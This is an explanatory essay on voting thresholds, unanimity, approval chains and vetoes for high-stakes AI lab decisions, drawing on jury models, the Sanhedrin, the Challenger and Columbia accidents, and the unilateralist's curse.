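The best quorum can also be far below half. Marshall and colleagues assume that voters already consider how bad each kind of mistake would be, so if acting wrongly is ten times as bad as wrongly holding back, people vote to act only when they are very confident. In one such case, where each person would vote to act about 17% of the time when it was right and 2.5% of the time when it was wrong, a quorum of 3.5% works well. A lab that asks "Should we go ahead?" may get answers like these from its more cautious staff, and setting a high threshold would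 then count their caution twice. Asking "Is this step safe?" and weighing the possible mistakes afterwards avoids some of this confusion.

All these thresholds depend on knowing the two rates. If staff vote "go" 70% of the time when stopping is right, instead of 55%, the 72-vote rule will approve more than 40% of dangerous steps. If staff are more cautious than the lab believes and vote "go" only 60% of the time when going is right, the same rule will block almost every safe step.

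A lab could estimate the rates by asking staff to judge old cases whose outcomes it knows, or safety tests with a planted fault. Suppose it has only ten cases where stopping was right, and the share voting "go" typically varies by 15 percentage points from one case to the next. The average could then be wrong by about ten points in either direction, a span as wide as the range from 55% to 75%. The rates may also shift once votes have consequences. Employees who learn that a launch needs 72 votes may vote "go" more readily than they did in the practice cases.

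### Why unanimity can backfire

Requiring everyone to agree can change how people vote, so it may be less safe than it seems. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who consider when their own vote could matter. Under unanimity, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If the others have all seen evidence of guilt, the defendant is probably guilty, so a juror with weak evidence of innocence has a reason to ignore it. When everyone reasons this way, a unanimous conviction no longer shows that everyone's evidence pointed to guilt.

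The effect can be large. Suppose 12 reviewers must decide whether a step is safe. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, safe and dangerous steps are equally common, and both mistakes are equally bad. If the reviewers all voted according to their evidence, a unanimity rule would almost never let a dangerous step through. But in the model's equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own vote, reviewers whose evidence suggests danger still vote to go ahead about 82% of the time. The group then approves 21% of dangerous steps and blocks 48% of safe ones. If approval required only seven votes, those figures would be 4% and 12%.

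Adding reviewers doesn't help when approval must be unanimous. A group of three would approve 14% of dangerous steps, and a group of twelve would approve 21%, because each added reviewer gives the others another reason to discount their own doubts.

The model leaves out discussion, which is most of what juries do. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added limited communication and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial. If jurors can take a non-binding vote first, they learn what the others' evidence suggests and no longer have to guess. If a mistrial is possible, acquittal also requires unanimity, so one juror's vote can matter when all the others favour acquittal as well as when they all favour conviction. Coughlan found general conditions under which, with either change, jurors would vote honestly and unanimity would work better than any other rule.

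*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity. When participants could not communicate, the three rules gave significantly different results, much as the theory predicts. When they could, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule. But talking was free in these experiments. When speaking costs something, people say less under most rules, and the differences return.

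It is less clear whether requiring unanimity encourages people to talk. Feddersen told Chen in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that it "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". A lab that requires unanimity should therefore hold a discussion and a straw poll before the binding vote.

### When everyone agrees too easily

A unanimous vote can also suggest that someone arranged the result. The Sanhedrin, the Talmudic high court, had a rule that if every judge voted to convict in a capital case, the accused went free. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan interprets the rule as a defence against a ruler who could force the judges to convict. Judges under such pressure would all vote to convict whether or not the accused was guilty, but if they were free to disagree, at least one usually would.

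The same arithmetic applies to the 15 reviewers whose unanimous "go" vote gave 99% certainty. Suppose there is a 1% chance that managers have pressured all 15 into agreeing. Without pressure, the group would be unanimous only 1.3% of the time even if going ahead was right, so pressure is almost as likely to explain a unanimous vote as free agreement is. The odds that going ahead is right therefore fall from 105 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. A vote of 14 to 1 would be better evidence, giving odds of 43 to 1, because a group under that kind of pressure would have no dissenter.

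A manager who knew this could arrange for one person to dissent, although Dewan argues that doing so is harder than forcing everybody to agree. A lab needn't reject every unanimous "go". It could check how the reviewers reached it and ask an outsider to look for objections nobody raised. Dewan also points to the Sanhedrin's practice of having the most junior judges vote first, so that they couldn't defer to their seniors.

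### Chains of approval

Most companies pass a proposal up through several levels, each of which can reject it, instead of holding a ballot. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares such hierarchies with polyarchies, in which any one unit can approve a project. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees that require a set number of approvals.

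The table applies these rules to three people with the same voting habits as the staff in the go/stop example.

| Rule | Safe steps approved | Dangerous steps approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 75% | 55% |
| Any one of three can approve | 98% | 91% |
| Two of three must approve | 84% | 57% |
| All three must approve | 42% | 17% |

Requiring a chain of three approvals stops most dangerous steps, but also most safe ones. The odds that an approved step is safe are still only 2.5 to 1, so three approvals are far from enough when the loss from a dangerous step is 99 times the gain from a safe one.

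Sah and Stiglitz show that a committee should require more than a majority if the average project would lose money and members wrongly approve bad projects at least as often as they wrongly reject good ones. A high-stakes AI decision can meet both conditions. The number of approvals required should grow with the committee's size, but more slowly.

Hierarchies also save work, because the higher levels never see a project that a lower level has rejected. In the example, an average of 1.85 people review a dangerous step, compared with three in a committee. But the model assumes that the structure doesn't affect how often people make mistakes. Someone who knows that two others will also check a report may read it less carefully. If this raised each person's rate of approving dangerous steps from 55% to 82%, a three-level hierarchy would approve them about as often as one careful reader working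 alone.

### Challenger and the engineers' objection

A chain of approvals can fail even when people at the bottom see the danger, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch would be exceptionally cold. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. In a conference call with NASA, the company recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the joints had flown.

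NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's team left the call to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. A senior executive then asked the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers voted to recommend the launch, without asking the engineers to vote. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

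The four managers were unanimous, but the people who knew most about the joints had no vote. The presidential commission that investigated found that the officials who made the final launch decision had not known of Thiokol's original recommendation. NASA had several levels of approval, and the objection never got past the lower ones.

The managers had also reversed the burden of proof. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they would have had to prove it was safe. With so much at stake, uncertainty should have been enough to delay the flight by a day. But the engineers' case was incomplete. Part of the argument concerned earlier flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission also looked at the undamaged flights and found that all four flights with joints below 65°F had O-ring damage, compared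 with three of the 20 warmer ones. Giving the engineers a veto would probably have saved the crew, and a better analysis of the data they already had might have done so too.

NASA reformed its safety organisation after the accident, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing. Engineers had asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers did not obtain them. The accident board found that the engineers had again been expected to prove there was a danger.

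NASA then gave its engineering and safety officials authority independent of the managers responsible for a project's budget and schedule. It also adopted formal rules for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a dissenting opinion. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, and take the dispute to the next level of management. It can go as far as the agency's head.

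These rules did not give every objector a veto. In June 2006, at the readiness review for the shuttle *Discovery*, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted "no-go" because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal. *Discovery* returned safely, but that is weak evidence that the decision was right, because even a flight with a one in 50 chance of disaster would have a 98% chance of ending well.

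NASA makes it easier to stop a countdown than to continue it. On launch day, the director polls the team responsible for each system, and one "no-go" can hold the launch. A mistaken hold usually delays the launch by a day or so, and each team judges a question it understands, often against limits written in advance. An AI lab could copy this for a training run that it can restart. But it would be harder to write such limits for handing AI research over to AI systems, because nobody has done it.

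### When one lab is enough

Even a perfect voting rule inside one lab can't stop another lab from going ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which several people or organisations can each take a step that affects everyone. Even if all of them want what is best for the world, the most optimistic one decides. The step therefore happens too often, and the problem grows with the number who could take it. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is:

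P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here N is the number of actors and p is each one's chance of wrongly choosing to act. If five labs each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly choosing "go", there is a 67% chance that at least one will do so. The most mistaken lab determines the result, even if the average judgement of the five is excellent.

A careful vote in only one of the five labs helps little. If that lab never wrongly went ahead and the other four did not change, the chance that at least one lab wrongly goes ahead would fall only from 67% to 59%. To bring it down to 1%, every lab would have to keep its own chance of a wrong "go" to about 0.2%. The 67-vote rule, which has an error rate of 1.4%, would not be strict enough, but the 72-vote rule would. A lab that wants the whole industry to be safe should therefore require more certainty than if it were the only one deciding.

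Repeating a ballot creates a similar problem. Each time a lab that needs 67 votes considers a dangerous step, it has a 1.4% chance of approving it. If its leaders could ask again every month, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken approval would reach 13% after ten ballots. The rules should specify how long the lab must wait, or what new evidence it needs, before voting again.

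Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies. The actors could share their evidence, or each could raise its own standard to allow for the others. They could also let one of them decide for all. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, since one arbitrary lab would wrongly choose "go" only 20% of the time. A majority vote does better because it also cancels out some individual mistakes. Suppose each lab is right 80% of the time, whether the step is safe or dangerous:

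| Rule for the five labs | Dangerous step goes ahead | Safe step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab may go ahead | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three of five must agree | 6% | 6% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

If the odds that the step is safe start out even, a vote of four to one in favor raises them to 64 to 1. That is enough to go ahead if a wrong "go" does 20 times as much harm as a wrong "stop", but if it does 99 times as much, all five should have to agree. As with staff votes, a joint vote by the labs would add little protection if they all relied on the same flawed safety method.

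A joint rule also needs a way to check that everyone is following it. On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked all the labs to immediately set up a pacing framework that would be "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The *Pacing the Frontier* petition had asked the US government to help build verification tools, but the legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not suggest how many labs would have to agree before speeding up again.

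Scientists have made such an agreement before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. However, the scientists weren't competing with trillion-dollar companies, and they reached agreement by consensus, without setting a required number of votes.

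Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should vote. Counting only those able to take the step may favour action, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have developed the ability to take it. A vote among the five leading labs would leave out researchers who refused to build such systems, as well as everyone else at risk. It might also be unfair to give a vote to a lab that would go ahead whatever the result.

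### The price of an easy veto

Vetoes create the opposite problem, because when any member of a group can block a step, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same problem with the sign reversed, and mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If 20 people at a lab could each veto a training run, and each independently vetoed 2% of safe runs, together they would block about a third of safe runs.

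Those blocked runs may harm people outside the lab, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment that AI could have helped find. People with a veto also have little chance to improve their judgment, because the lab may never learn whether a step they blocked was safe. And they can demand something unrelated in return for their agreement.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the theory, argues that acting without general consent has usually benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that whistleblowers such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, might have failed their test. They answered that people may remember the successes more easily than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.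 The historical objection is also weaker for irreversible steps, because society can drop a bad idea after trying it but may not recover from losing control of AI.

Rivals also affect the calculation, because a lab should count only the harm that its own decision would change. Suppose there were a 50% chance that another company would cause the same disaster if this lab stopped. The extra loss from wrongly going ahead would then be about 50 times the gain instead of 99, and the required certainty would fall from 99% to 98%. It would fall further if the lab could use its lead to make the technology safer.

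This argument is tempting for every lab and rests on guesses about rivals. Even when it is true, it may do little to justify going ahead. In the example, a lab that was 90% sure a step was safe would still have to stop. That confidence would be enough only if its rival were almost certain to cause the same disaster.

A lab can reduce the delay from mistaken vetoes by limiting how long vetoes last. For example, it could let one qualified reviewer stop a run for two weeks, and require others to confirm the objection to extend the delay. A false alarm would then delay the run by two weeks at most, and the reviewer would have time to collect evidence that might persuade the others. The time limit should end the reviewer's power to block the step alone, but it should not automatically approve the step. Otherwise managers could wait for the objection to expire.
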